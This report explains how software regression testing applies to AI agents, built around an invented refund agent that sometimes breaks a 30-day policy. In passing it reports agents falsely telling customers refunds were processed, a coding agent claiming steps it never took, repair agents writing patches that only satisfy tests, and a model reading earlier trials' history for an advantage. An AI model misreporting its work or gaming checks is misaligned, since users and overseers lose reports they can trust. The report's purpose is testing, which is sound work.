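# What software regression testing offers for managing AI agent failures, and where it stops working

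## How regression testing works, and what an AI agent changes

Regression testing means rerunning a program's existing tests after the program changes, to check that what worked before still works. A regression is a failure, after a change, of something that used to work. The verb "regress" means going back to an earlier and usually worse state, according to the textbook chapter *Test Selection, Minimization, and Prioritization for Regression Testing*. Almost any change can cause a regression, including a new feature, a bug fix, or a newer version of a library that another company maintains. Passing tests do not prove that no bug remains. In their survey of the research, *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, Yoo and Harman (2010) describe the aim as confidence that a change does not harm existing behaviour.

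A single test can be very small. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on how Google tests its software, includes one that runs a calculator to subtract 5 from 2 and compares the result with −3. The test has a known input, an expected result and a comparison that is either true or false. A test suite is the set of such tests that a team keeps for one system.

An oracle is whatever is used to decide whether an output is right. For the calculator, it is the number −3. It can also be a rule (no account may fall below zero), a person who reads the output or, more recently, a language model acting as judge. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They treat the human reader as a last resort, for cases where no specification or automatic check will do, and a laborious one, since someone has to inspect every result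 by hand.

### From a change to a fix

Most teams that test this way also practise continuous integration, which means merging code changes often and testing them automatically as they arrive. Fowler (2024), in *Continuous Integration*, says each person should merge at least once a day and walks through an imaginary example. He copies the current code and runs all the tests before changing anything, so that he won't later mistake someone else's error for his own. He adds a calculation and tests for it. Then he pulls in the changes his colleagues have merged and runs all the tests again, and this time one fails.

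The failing test gives Fowler a clue, but he learns more from the list of changes he has just pulled in. A colleague had moved some logic out of a function and into the places that call it, and had corrected every call that existed at the time, but Fowler had not yet written his. He makes the same correction, reruns the tests, sees them pass and sends his code to the shared version, where a server builds and tests it again.

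That is the whole cycle of change, rerun, failure, diagnosis and fix. The diagnosis took minutes because the code had worked an hour earlier and only a handful of changes had arrived since. It also helped that the test would fail every time he ran it until he found the cause. Under these conditions a team can require every test to pass. Fowler's rule is that "99.9% green is still red", where green is the color testing tools use for a passing suite and red the color for a failing one.

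Test suites grow because teams add tests for new features and for the bugs they find. PHPUnit's *Testing Practices*, part of the manual for a testing tool, gives the typical advice to find the smallest reliable way to reproduce a defect, write a test for it, fix the defect, and keep the test so that a later change is less likely to undo the repair. Bender describes how the team behind Google's search server adopted a similar policy. In 2005 the project was in trouble, and at one point more than 80% of its releases contained bugs that affected users and that the team had to roll back. The technical lead then required tests with every code change and had them run continuously. Within a year, emergency releases fell by half, while the number of changes kept reaching new records. The server now has tens of thousands of tests. This is Google's own account of one project, with no comparison project,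 so it illustrates the practice more than it proves that the practice works.

Rerunning all of them after every change ("retest-all" in the literature) gets expensive. Lou and colleagues, in another survey, report that Google's engineers saw their regression testing time grow quadratically and that the company runs more than 100 million tests a day. Researchers have worked on three kinds of relief:

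- Test selection runs only some of the tests after a change, usually the ones that exercise the parts that changed.
- Test prioritization orders the tests so that failures show up sooner.
- Test minimization permanently drops tests that duplicate what other tests already check.

Yoo and Harman point out that all three assume a pool of tests already exists. Research on reusing old tests also mostly assumes that the code has changed but the specification has not, so the old expected answers are still correct. Regression testing also depends on a trustworthy suite. Engineers stop believing in a suite with many flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same version of the software. Some teams check their suite by planting small deliberate faults, called mutants, to see whether any test catches them.

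### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are pieces of ordinary software that do things like look up an order or send an email. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. An agent's mistake can therefore do more than produce a bad answer, as a chatbot's would, because the agent may have already sent an email by the time anyone notices.

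An agent has four parts, and each can change separately:

- The system prompt is the set of standing instructions, in plain language, that the model receives before a conversation starts.
- The tools are the functions and services that the model can call.
- The model is the trained network that reads all this and produces the next step.
- The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs its steps, tools, memory and permissions.

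*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by nearly the same four parts, but uses the term "orchestration logic" instead of "harness". "Harness" is a recent term, and its definition varies. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes the operational configuration as well as the software, and Anthropic includes the instructions. For testing, it makes sense to treat the prompt separately, because a team can change it without touching any code, and the agent may then behave differently.

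The environment is everything outside these parts that the agent reads and acts on, including the order database, other companies' services, web pages and customers. It changes even when the team changes nothing. For example, if a delivery company renames one of its status codes, the agent's next hundred conversations will contain a word that no earlier conversation did.

If another company hosts the model, it can also change without the team knowing. Bhardwaj sketches an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday. By Wednesday the provider has silently updated the model, the figure is 71%, and the team learns of it from customer complaints. He names no company and offers no data for these numbers, so the example shows how such a regression could happen but isn't evidence of how often it does. Yoo and Harman already warned that third-party components are hard to retest because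 their users cannot see inside them, but in an AI agent such a component now makes most of the decisions.

So events other than code merges should also trigger a rerun. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite that runs again whenever the provider or model version changes, the team alters its prompt templates or how it ranks retrieved documents, or the documents themselves get a major update.

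### A refund agent with a fault

This report uses an invented example from here on. A shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase, so the agent must refuse later requests. It nearly always does, but when a customer with an older order mentions an illness, it grants the refund in about 1 in 20 conversations.

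The team can edit the refund tool's code so that it rejects any order older than 30 days. Ordinary tests can check that code, and it blocks late refunds whatever the model writes, though the agent may still promise a refund that never arrives. The team could instead edit the prompt, for example by adding that illness does not extend the deadline, but the agent might then start turning away sick customers who are still within it. Or the team could switch to another model, which might handle illness correctly but get something else wrong.

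To find out whether a change helped, the team needs an eval, which consists of one or more test tasks for an AI system and a way to grade the results. One task might give the agent an order from 41 days ago and a simulated customer who says she has been in hospital. Each run of the agent on a task is called a trial. The code, model or person that scores the trial is called the grader, and it serves as the eval's oracle.

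Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that tells a customer "Your flight has been booked" when the database may or may not contain a reservation, so the grader needs to check the database. For the refund task, a few lines of code can likewise check the shop's records for a refund. Judging whether the refusal was kind requires a different grader, probably a language model with written criteria. Anthropic's sample task for a support agent combines both kinds of grader. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund under a limit, and a model judges whether it showed empathy.

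The same guide separates capability evals from regression evals. Capability evals measure what an agent can do and should start with a low pass rate. Regression evals measure whether it still handles what it used to and should pass nearly 100% of the time, whereas Fowler's rule has no allowance for failures. The refund agent passes 95% of its trials on the illness task, so the shop pays out wrongly in one such conversation out of twenty.

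### Four properties that agents weaken

Classical regression testing relies on repeatable runs, a known right answer, a traceable link from change to behaviour, and a bounded set of inputs. Ordinary programs have these properties imperfectly. The refund tool's code, taken alone, has them about as fully as any program does, but the agent as a whole has much less of each.

The calculator returns −3 every time the test runs. Google's engineers try to keep bigger programs equally repeatable under test. Bender reports that their smallest class of test may not use the network or the disk, since these are main sources of slowness and variation. An agent's results can vary for several reasons at once. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lists a model whose computation is not reproducible bit for bit, tools that read changing state, and a path of many steps that a rerun rarely repeats. The refund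 agent passes a single trial of the illness task 95% of the time with the fault still in place. If the trials are independent, it will pass twenty in a row about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$).

Even the definition of a regression has to change for agents. Bhardwaj writes the ordinary definition as $f'(x) \neq f(x)$, meaning that the new version's output differs from the old version's for the same input. For agents he substitutes $p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{base}} - \delta$, where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the pass rates of the new and old versions, and $\delta$ is the threshold a drop must exceed to count. A single trial, whether it passes or fails, can't establish that. Ma and colleagues, whose work on toxicity detection is the starting point for *CASPER* (2026), similarly propose looking for regressions in groups of related tests, whereas traditional practice treats one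 failing test as enough.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, observe that the same request can have many acceptable responses, and that what is acceptable may depend on who is asking. The right answer is easy to define for the refund task, because the policy fixes the outcome and only the wording can vary. Other tasks are less clear than they look. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a public benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark scored this as a failure, while Anthropic considers it a better solution for the user, though the airline might disagree. A refund agent that found a way around the 30-day limit would also please the customer, but this is the fault its team wants to remove.

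Tracing a failure back to a change is harder with an agent than it was for Fowler, who could read through the few changes he had just pulled in. A sentence in a system prompt reaches the model in every conversation, so a developer who edits it can't pick out one function's tests to rerun. Huo and colleagues note that an agent can misread an instruction at the first step and show the consequences only at the end of the run, and runs on software-repair tasks often exceed 40 steps. A developer may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, an unlucky sample, a temporary condition in the environment, or some combination of these. There may also have been no change in anything the team owns.

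The last property concerns inputs. There are a great many pairs of numbers, but a programmer can divide them into a few kinds, test each kind, and measure which lines and branches of the code the tests have executed. The refund agent takes free text from customers, plus whatever its tools return. Illness may appear as a flu, a sick child, a delayed operation, or a remark about the hospital car park in the fourth message. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent's test suite covers enough, and that practitioners decide project by project. Line coverage can't replace such a standard, because a suite can execute every line of the harness and the refund tool without including a case where the customer has been ill.

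## Three views on how far the practice carries over

People who build and test agents disagree about how much of regression testing still works for agents. Some would keep the practice and adjust it. Others think a test should estimate how often an agent succeeds, because a single pass or fail is weak evidence. A third group expects users to make requests that no stored suite contains, and would put most of its effort into monitoring the agent in use. Several of the most outspoken participants sell products that fit their view. They support it with argument and their own experience, and none of them compares teams that work in different ways.

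### Keep the practice and adjust it

Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evals describes teams that get by on manual checks until their agent has many users. Users then complain that the agent feels worse after an update, and the team can't tell whether they are right. The team reproduces each problem by hand, fixes it and hopes nothing else broke. Anthropic proposes the remedy that software teams used for this problem long before agents: "failures become test cases, test cases prevent regressions." It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which can be enough because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. After that, looking after evals should be "as routine as maintaining unit tests" (small tests of single pieces of code).

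The main adjustment is the split between capability evals, which start with low scores, and regression evals, which should stay near 100%. Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to learn to divide a refund between two payment cards, and the agent succeeds in 3 trials out of 10. That task belongs in a capability eval, while refusing a refund on an ordinary 41-day-old order belongs in a regression eval. Once the agent divides refunds reliably, the task can "graduate", in Anthropic's term, to the regression suite, which the team reruns to check that the agent can still do it.

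Averaging capability and regression evals together can hide a regression. If ten new tasks rise from 30% to 60% while ten old ones fall from 100% to 90%, the average climbs from 65% to 75%, and the team may not notice that the update broke something. The distinction also explains advice that otherwise looks contradictory. Willison (2025) reports in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* that Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evals with Shreya Shankar, regards a 100% pass rate as a sign that the evals are too easy. That makes sense for capability evals but not for regression evals.

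Some teams already work this way. Anthropic reports that Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions. *Building an internal agent*, a post on the developer's blog lethain, describes a team that ran unit tests and other automatic checks on every proposed code change, then added evals because a prompt can work badly even when the code beneath it is correct. Neither account gives failure rates before and after adopting the practice, so they show that it is workable but not how much it helps.

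Anthropic doesn't say how close to 100% is close enough, so a team could still argue over whether the refund agent's 95% on the illness task is acceptable.

### Replace the verdict with a success rate

Bhardwaj thinks the pass-or-fail verdict itself has to go. In *AgentAssay*, a technical report from March 2026, he argues that the question to ask of an agent is "does it pass with sufficient probability?" An ordinary test asserts $f(x) = y$, meaning that input $x$ produces exactly the output $y$. He replaces this with

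$$\mathbb{P}[f(x) \models \phi] \ge \theta,$$

which means that the output meets a requirement $\phi$ with a probability of at least $\theta$. For the refund agent, $\phi$ might be "the shop's records show no refund" and $\theta$ might be 0.99. The team then has to choose $\theta$, and so has to decide how many wrongful refunds it will tolerate. A test can also end as inconclusive when there have been too few trials to decide.

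Bhardwaj's case is strongest where a team compares two versions of an agent. Suppose the refund agent passes 19 of 20 trials before a prompt edit and 17 of 20 after it. An unchanged agent could easily produce both results, so the team has learned very little about the edit. Bhardwaj complains that the popular evaluation tools measure how good an agent is but not whether it got worse. He also treats an agent's variation as a normal property that tests have to accommodate, whereas software engineers usually treat flakiness as a defect to remove.

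James Austin of Replit, whose agent builds apps for people who may not be programmers, points out in a talk summarised by ZenML that a failure that happens 5% of the time takes about 20 runs to show up. That is only an average, and the refund agent still has a 36% chance of passing twenty trials in a row.

The obvious objection is cost. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real drop. Testing 50 scenarios would therefore take 5,000 runs. He puts a complex run at $5 to $15, so one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. However, his own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each, and at that rate the same check would cost around $150. A team with a short, cheap agent may already be able to afford this kind of testing, but a team whose agent works for hours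 probably can't.

*AgentAssay* describes a tool that Bhardwaj built himself, and other people should reproduce its claimed savings before anyone relies on them. His point about chance doesn't depend on the tool. Anthropic accepts the same point and recommends several trials per task because results vary between runs. But Anthropic uses repeated trials to get steadier scores, which people then interpret, while Bhardwaj wants a statistical rule, fixed in advance, to decide whether a release goes ahead.

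### Rely mainly on production

Engineers call the live system with real users "production". The argument over its role became heated in September 2025. On 3 September, *A/B testing can't keep up with AI* (Li and Goyal, 2025) attacked the standard way of measuring a change in production. In an A/B test, a random share of users gets the new version, and the team compares their results with those of users who keep the old one. Li and Goyal say this made sense when each variant was expensive to build. Now that AI can produce dozens of variants, a team can score them all at once with evals, and they conclude that "When you can use evals instead of A/B tests, you should." They would still use A/B tests for a few questions, such as how users react to a slower model. Goyal runs Braintrust, which sells eval software.

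Eight days later, *Walking around the app* (Boykis, 2025) called the online debate "very vigorous" and came close to the opposite conclusion. Boykis considers daily checks of the product's live output the minimum, and testing before release a luxury for teams with the time and tools.

Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals*, a direct reply to Goyal, makes the fullest case for relying on monitoring in production. Raindrop sells monitoring for AI agents, and the author admits to having an incentive. The essay argues that evals come from failures someone has already found, so they "just become a collection of issues you already know about". It adds that users will ask for things the team never imagined, and that an agent may work on a request for hours in ways nobody predicted. In the essay's words, "The agents are too much to test. But not too much to monitor." According to the essay, companies tested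 heavily when they shipped software on CD-ROM because a bug could take years to fix, but a fix on the web takes minutes, so most teams now test the critical parts and monitor the rest.

Raindrop recommends about 100 test cases, rather than a large suite, to check that a change doesn't bring back known problems. The team then releases the change to a small sample of users. Small specialised models scan the conversations for trouble, such as an agent stuck in a loop or answering in the wrong language. The team combines the results with signals from users, such as a thumbs-down, then looks for patterns and counts how many people each problem affects.

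Examples of the surprises Raindrop has in mind are easy to find. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), Pesok imagines an app that counts the letter r in the names of fruit. A user lists eight fruits, from strawberry to raspberry, and the app counts five r's instead of eight. The request is reasonable, but the developer never tested it. Maggie Konstanty, a product manager at the internet company Prosus, told MLOps Community about a user who wanted shoes like LeBron James's. She said requests like that force a team to replace the cases it simulated with ones that users created.

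According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, its teams roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch because something they weren't trying to change got worse, such as the crash rate or the length of listening sessions. No eval or other test before launch had flagged those problems. The figure covers Spotify's experiments in general rather than agents specifically, so it doesn't measure how often an agent's evals miss a regression. It does show that a company with plenty of testing experience still learns a great deal from real users. Spotify's explanation is that evals check whether the output meets a quality standard, while experiments check whether users respond as the team predicted.

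One weakness of the CD-ROM argument is that a quick fix doesn't always undo the harm. The shop can correct its prompt in minutes, but that won't bring back the refunds it has already paid. Some kinds of monitoring would also miss those refunds. A customer who receives a refund against the rules is unlikely to press the thumbs-down button, so the team would need a check that compares refunds with order dates, and the team can't write that check until it knows about the problem.

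A/B testing also depends on volume. If the shop gets ten conversations a week in which a customer with a late order mentions an illness, the agent makes one wrongful refund every two weeks on average. An A/B test would need about a year to show that a fix had cut the rate from 5% to 1%, whereas simulated customers could provide the same number of conversations in a day. LangWatch's *Are evals dead?* is about right in saying that relying on A/B tests may be fine for a product with plenty of traffic and mistakes that do little harm, and that other products need more testing before release. LangWatch is a vendor too, but the refund example supports its point.

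### How much the views overlap

Hardly anyone wants to abandon stored tests. Raindrop's essay says the company needs its own evals to change its product without breaking it. In *Designing Agents* (2026), Ben Hylak, Raindrop's chief technology officer, asks for both tests of the whole system and tracking of production issues. Even hacktrace's blog post *evals are a scam and were being gaslit* attacks ready-made metrics like "toxicity" and "answer relevancy", and calls for teams to work out the metrics that matter for their own product. A blogger who signs as Steve spent a few months researching the backlash against evals and sees it as a reaction to suites that have never caught anything and that "no decision has ever hung on". That complaint is about bad suites, and Anthropic would presumably agree with it.

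Anthropic doesn't think evals are enough on their own. It warns that they create false confidence when they don't match what users do, and it recommends adding production monitoring, A/B tests, user feedback and regular reading of transcripts. It compares these layers to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which every slice has holes and the next slice catches some of what slips through. It also acknowledges that with monitoring, problems reach users before the team learns of them.

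The company behind Fin, a customer-service agent much like the shop's, combines all three approaches. Fin's *Why not just ship it* describes how engineers replay a few thousand past conversations through the current version and the changed one, so that any systematic difference comes from the change. They then run an A/B test, with the sample size calculated in advance and a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, much as Bhardwaj would want. The company then releases the change in stages, keeps monitoring, and adds each new kind of failure as a case in the next replay. It calls A/B tests "the gold standard" and has enough customers to run many of them. The podcast The Experimentation Edge reports up to two dozen running at once.

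One of Fin's own failures shows why the company keeps the automatic checks. In 2024 its engineers gave the agent the full conversation instead of a summary, which seemed an obvious improvement. The agent began telling customers that it had processed their refunds, which it had no ability to do. A language model judge flagged the false claims, and the company blocked the release and spent about two months on a better version. Fin's main business metric counts a conversation as resolved when the customer needs no human help afterwards. Customers who believed the claims might well have left satisfied, so the problem could have gone undetected for a while if Fin had relied on that metric.

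Replit's practice is similar. According to ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), Replit has seen updates do well in controlled tests and then make things worse for real users, so it runs A/B tests on most changes to its agent. It also groups records of live sessions by what went wrong. One small but growing group revealed a fault in how the agent set up new projects. Replit's automated system proposed a patch, added a regression test and ran the company's benchmark to check that ordinary cases still worked. Engineers approved the release the same day. Replit followed the old advice to fix a defect and keep a test for it, but it found the defect in production.

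So the disagreement is mostly about how much weight each kind of evidence should have in a release decision, and how a team should divide its limited time. It can be reduced to seven questions.

1. Should a team write a permanent test for every failure it finds, or will it end up with a large collection of problems it already knows about?
2. After editing a prompt or switching models, can a team still pick out the tests that the change could affect, or does it have to rerun them all?
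3. Can a team use a test's record of past failures to decide what to run first and what to skip, when some of those failures were bad luck?
4. If a team plants deliberate faults in an agent to check its test suite, how can it tell a test that caught the fault from one that failed by chance?
5. When a test passes and fails without any change, should the team repair the test or accept the variation and estimate a success rate?
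6. Can a team keep a suite correct and affordable for years while the models, the shop's policies and the customers' requests all change?
7. How much does a passed suite tell a team about what the agent will do with real users, and how much of that can it learn only in production?

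## Writing a failing test for every failure

The old advice for fixing a bug is to write the smallest test that reproduces it, watch the test fail, fix the code, watch the test pass, and keep the test.

Suppose the shop has added a check to its refund tool that rejects late requests, but the programmer made it one day too strict, so it also rejects refunds for orders exactly 30 days old. After a customer complains, the programmer writes a test that creates an order from 30 days ago, requests a refund and passes only if the tool approves it. If the test fails, the complaint was accurate and she knows what triggers the bug. She keeps the test small because one that also logs a customer in and sends an email could fail for reasons unrelated to dates.

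Watching the test fail shows that it can detect the bug. If she had dated the order 29 days ago by mistake, the test would pass both before and after the fix, and she might never notice the error. She then corrects the comparison and reruns the test. Nothing else has changed, so a pass shows that her edit removed this particular failure. The test becomes useful again if someone rewrites the date code two years later and makes the same mistake.

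Kent Beck's book *Test-Driven Development: By Example* popularised the same order of work for new code, where developers write a failing test and then the code that makes it pass. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, are strict about applying it to bugs, and don't consider one fixed until they have added tests that would reveal it. They have added thousands of tests this way. They also keep the inputs that exposed bugs during fuzzing, in which a program feeds the database large amounts of malformed data, and rerun them as part of the standard tests. SQLite is an extreme case, with 590 times as much test code as database code.

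### How common the practice is

Developers say it is good to add a test when fixing a bug. *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, Yoon and Yoo, 2022) cites a survey of hundreds of developers in which average agreement with this convention was 4.4 out of 5.

Kang and his co-authors examined 1,000 popular Java projects on GitHub and counted the tests that developers had added in changes linked to a reported issue. In the median project, these came to 28.4% of the size of the current test suite.

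The researchers didn't check whether the tests were still there, so that number isn't the share of today's tests that began as bug reports. It also covers only the 300 projects with at least one such change. Another 250 projects had tests of the right type but no sign of the practice, and including them would lower the median considerably. Some of those 250 may follow the practice but record their bugs differently, as the researchers believe Google's Guava library does.

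Agent developers follow the convention about half the time, even for bugs in ordinary code. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) excluded projects that had no tests, collected reported bugs in the harnesses of the remaining open-source agents, and found that 47.11% of the fixes came with a test.

None of this shows how often the kept tests catch a returning bug. SQLite's developers are confident that theirs do, but they don't publish a count.

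### Writing the test automatically

Reproducing the bug is often the slow part, because somebody has to turn a prose bug report into code that fails. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* that Google's developers usually write the test alongside the fix, since writing it requires some understanding of the cause.

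LIBRO, which Kang and colleagues built, uses a language model to write failing tests from bug reports. It gives the model a report and asks it many times for a self-contained example that reproduces the issue. It inserts each answer into the existing test file that shares the most vocabulary with it, then keeps the tests that run and fail. If many of them fail in the same way, LIBRO treats that as a sign that they have found the bug. In one example, someone reported that a mathematics library treats two "not a number" values as equal, although they are unequal under the relevant standard. The model wrote a test asserting that the two values are unequal, as the report implied.

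LIBRO reproduced 251 of 750 bugs in a standard collection. The model could have seen some of those bugs during training, so a second test used 31 newer reports. The success rate was about the same.

Google's version is an agent that can search the company's code, edit test files and run them. The researchers tried it on 80 bugs that engineers had already fixed, with 20 attempts at each, and told it which files contained the bug. It wrote at least one failing test for 85% of the bugs, but only 28% of the bugs had a failing test that passed once the researchers applied the engineers' fix. A test can fail because the test itself is wrong, and for about two-thirds of the bugs with a failing test, none of the tests had captured the bug.

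When Cheng, Tufano and colleagues gave Google's automatic repair system one of the good generated tests for each bug, it produced a fix that passed the engineers' own test for 17 of 23 bugs, compared with 13 without the generated tests. That is a best case, because the researchers needed the known fix to tell which generated tests were good.

Many repair agents now write their own reproduction of a bug before they try to fix it. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes several that do this on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs where the grading tests are hidden from the agents. One of them also runs its reproduction several times to check that the result stays the same, which matters more when the program under test is itself an agent.

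### Fixes that only satisfy the test

A fix can pass its test and still be wrong. A calculator that returns −3 for every calculation would pass a test that subtracts 5 from 2. No sensible programmer would write that, but a program that searches for any change that makes a failing test pass might well produce something similar. Smith and colleagues studied this problem, called "overfitting", in 2015. An overfitted patch fits the supplied tests but not the intended behaviour they represent.

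Language models still write patches that pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), a repair agent produced patches that passed the tests for 73% of bugs reported by automatic tools and 25.6% of bugs reported by people. When researchers read the patches, they found a valid one for only 43% of the tool-reported bugs and 17.9% of the human-reported ones.

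The gap was wider for agent harnesses. Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues tried three repair agents on 200 harness bugs. The best agent's patches passed the test for 19.5% of the bugs but were correct for only 9%, so a developer who merged every passing patch would have merged more bad fixes than good ones. The researchers counted a patch as correct if it was equivalent to the developers' own, so they may have rejected a few good alternatives. All three agents used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better on both measures.

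Weak tests can also inflate agents' benchmark scores. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes two reviews of SWE-bench results. Both found that many apparent successes came from solutions that had leaked to the agent or from tests too weak to reject incorrect patches. Success rates fell by more than half once the reviewers removed those cases.

One remedy is to grade the fix on inputs its author has never seen. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in scientific software, gives the repair agent a small example of the problem and tests its patch with hidden checks. These vary the size of the data, the order of the inputs and the values at the edges of the allowed range, so a patch that handles only the example will fail some of them.

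### Reproducing an agent's failure

How well the five steps work for an agent depends on where the fault is. Tests for harness bugs can replace the model with a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues allow this in the tests their tool generates, as long as the tests still run the faulty code. The tool reproduced up to 28% of 225 reported harness bugs, depending on the model it used, about twice as many as the best existing method for general software.

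The same method works for some bugs that depend on what the model writes. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, once crashed because it couldn't parse a model's reply, "Assistant, how can I help you today?" The model might rarely write that, but a developer who has saved the reply can feed it to the parser, see the same crash every time, and fix the bug as in any other program.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the LangChain crash in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, a study of bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles the response badly. They read 3,037 actively discussed issues from four agent projects and found 255 such bugs. The most common symptom, in 108 of them, was a silent error, where the agent seems to be working normally but the result is wrong.

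In one case, a coding agent told its user that it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request, but the harness had no record of any of those steps. A test for this failure has to compare the claims in the agent's saved reply with the log of what its tools did.

Failures are even harder to reproduce when the model's own choices cause them. Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Agent Fix Agent Issues?*, started with 201 reported issues in agent systems and reproduced 50. Building the benchmark took 500 person-hours, or about ten hours per reproduced issue. An early version of the paper, *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* (2025), gives the main reasons issues could not be reproduced: the model's output varied, outside services had changed since the report, or the report left out necessary details.

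The researchers ran each test three times and dropped any issue whose results were inconsistent. A benchmark needs repeatable tasks, but this rule would almost certainly have excluded the refund agent's fault. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance of three failures in a row is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. The benchmark therefore provides evidence about agent bugs that recur more reliably, and very little about occasional bad decisions like the refund agent's.

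### The 59-trial problem

The shop can still follow the convention, but watching the test fail now takes two checks. The first is whether the grader recognises the failure. The team can check this once, by running the grader on the saved conversation in which the agent paid a late refund. Anthropic also recommends keeping a reference solution for each task, a known good result that should pass every grader. Here it could be a conversation in which the agent politely refuses and the records show no refund. If the grader fails the bad conversation and passes the good one, it works on at least those two.

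The second check is whether the agent still makes the mistake in the test, and this needs repeated trials. If the agent fails 5% of the time and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ trials is $1 - 0.95^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

so the team needs 59 trials. The programmer with the day-30 bug needed one.

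Now suppose the team edits the prompt and runs another 59 trials, all of which pass. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, it can ask what rate $p$ would produce 59 clean trials only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{59} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/59} \approx 0.0495.$$

If the edited agent passes 59 trials in a row, the team can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 5%, which was the rate before the edit. That is evidence that the edit had some effect, since an unchanged agent would pass all 59 only about 5% of the time. But an agent whose failure rate had only halved, to 2.5%, would pass all 59 trials 22% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 trials without a failure, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995.

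The first batch of trials, run before the edit, matters as much as the second, though a team that has already seen the fault in production may be tempted to skip it. If the agent never fails in the first batch, the simulated customer may not be triggering the fault, and a clean run after the edit is then no evidence that the edit worked. A test with the order dated 29 days ago would have the same problem.

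Shortening the test takes many trials for the same reason. A programmer can delete a line from an ordinary test and see at once whether it still fails. If the shop's team removes the customer's opening message and the next 20 trials pass, the failure may depend on that message, or the trials may have passed by chance. Trying ten shorter versions with 59 trials each would take 590 trials. Keeping the conversation as the customer wrote it will often be less work.

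All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, which the team has to ensure. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail together. Shared state can also inflate an agent's results. In some of Anthropic's internal evals, its model gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. If the refund agent could see that someone had refused the same test order a minute ago, its 59 trials might provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

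### One conversation and the class it belongs to

Even 299 clean trials of one conversation only show what the agent does in that conversation. The day-30 bug was precisely defined, so a test with one order covered it. But "the customer mentions an illness" describes a huge number of conversations, and the agent may fail more often in some than in others.

Suppose one in ten of these customers mentions a hospital stay, and the agent wrongly pays half of that group and nobody else, so the overall failure rate is still 5%. A team that tests a customer just out of hospital has a 97% chance of seeing a failure within five trials, while one that tests a customer with flu could run thousands of trials without seeing any. This is a good reason to start from the conversation that went wrong instead of a tidy version written from memory, and to save the whole record, including the tool results and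 the versions of the prompt and model.

The fix can be too narrow in the same way. The team might add a line to the prompt saying that hospital stays do not extend the refund deadline. The hospital conversation would then pass, but the agent would still give a late refund to a customer with a sick child. This is overfitting again, and it is especially easy with a prompt because the author can write the failed case directly into it. Pasting in the whole conversation as an example of what not to do would make things worse, since the test would then check whether the agent can follow an example it has just read.

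A team could address this with something like the hidden checks in *SWE-bench Science*. One person could write the prompt edit after reading a few of the failed conversations, while a colleague holds back others in which the illness comes up in different ways. If the edit works on the conversations its author has seen but fails on the rest, the team hasn't fixed the general problem.

An edit can also overshoot, and a test suite that contains only late requests won't catch this. The agent could learn to refuse everyone who mentions an illness and still get a perfect score. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude. If a team tests only whether the agent searches when it should, it might end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore tested both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model can answer from memory,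 such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evals. Anthropic gives no figures for the improvement, but the same reasoning applies to any rule that an agent can apply too rarely or too often.

SQLite's developers do something similar with numerical limits. Their tests go right up to each limit and then beyond it, and special markers in the code let them confirm that they have tested both sides. For the refund agent, a small set of cases could cover both illness and the deadline:

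| Order age | Illness mentioned | Right outcome | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 days | Yes | Refuse | The original fault is still there |
| 41 days | No | Refuse | The edit has weakened the ordinary rule |
| 12 days | Yes | Refund | The agent now turns away sick customers |
| 12 days | No | Refund | The agent has become too strict in general |
| 30 days | Yes | Refund | The agent ends the period too early |
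| 31 days | Yes | Refuse | The agent ends the period too late |

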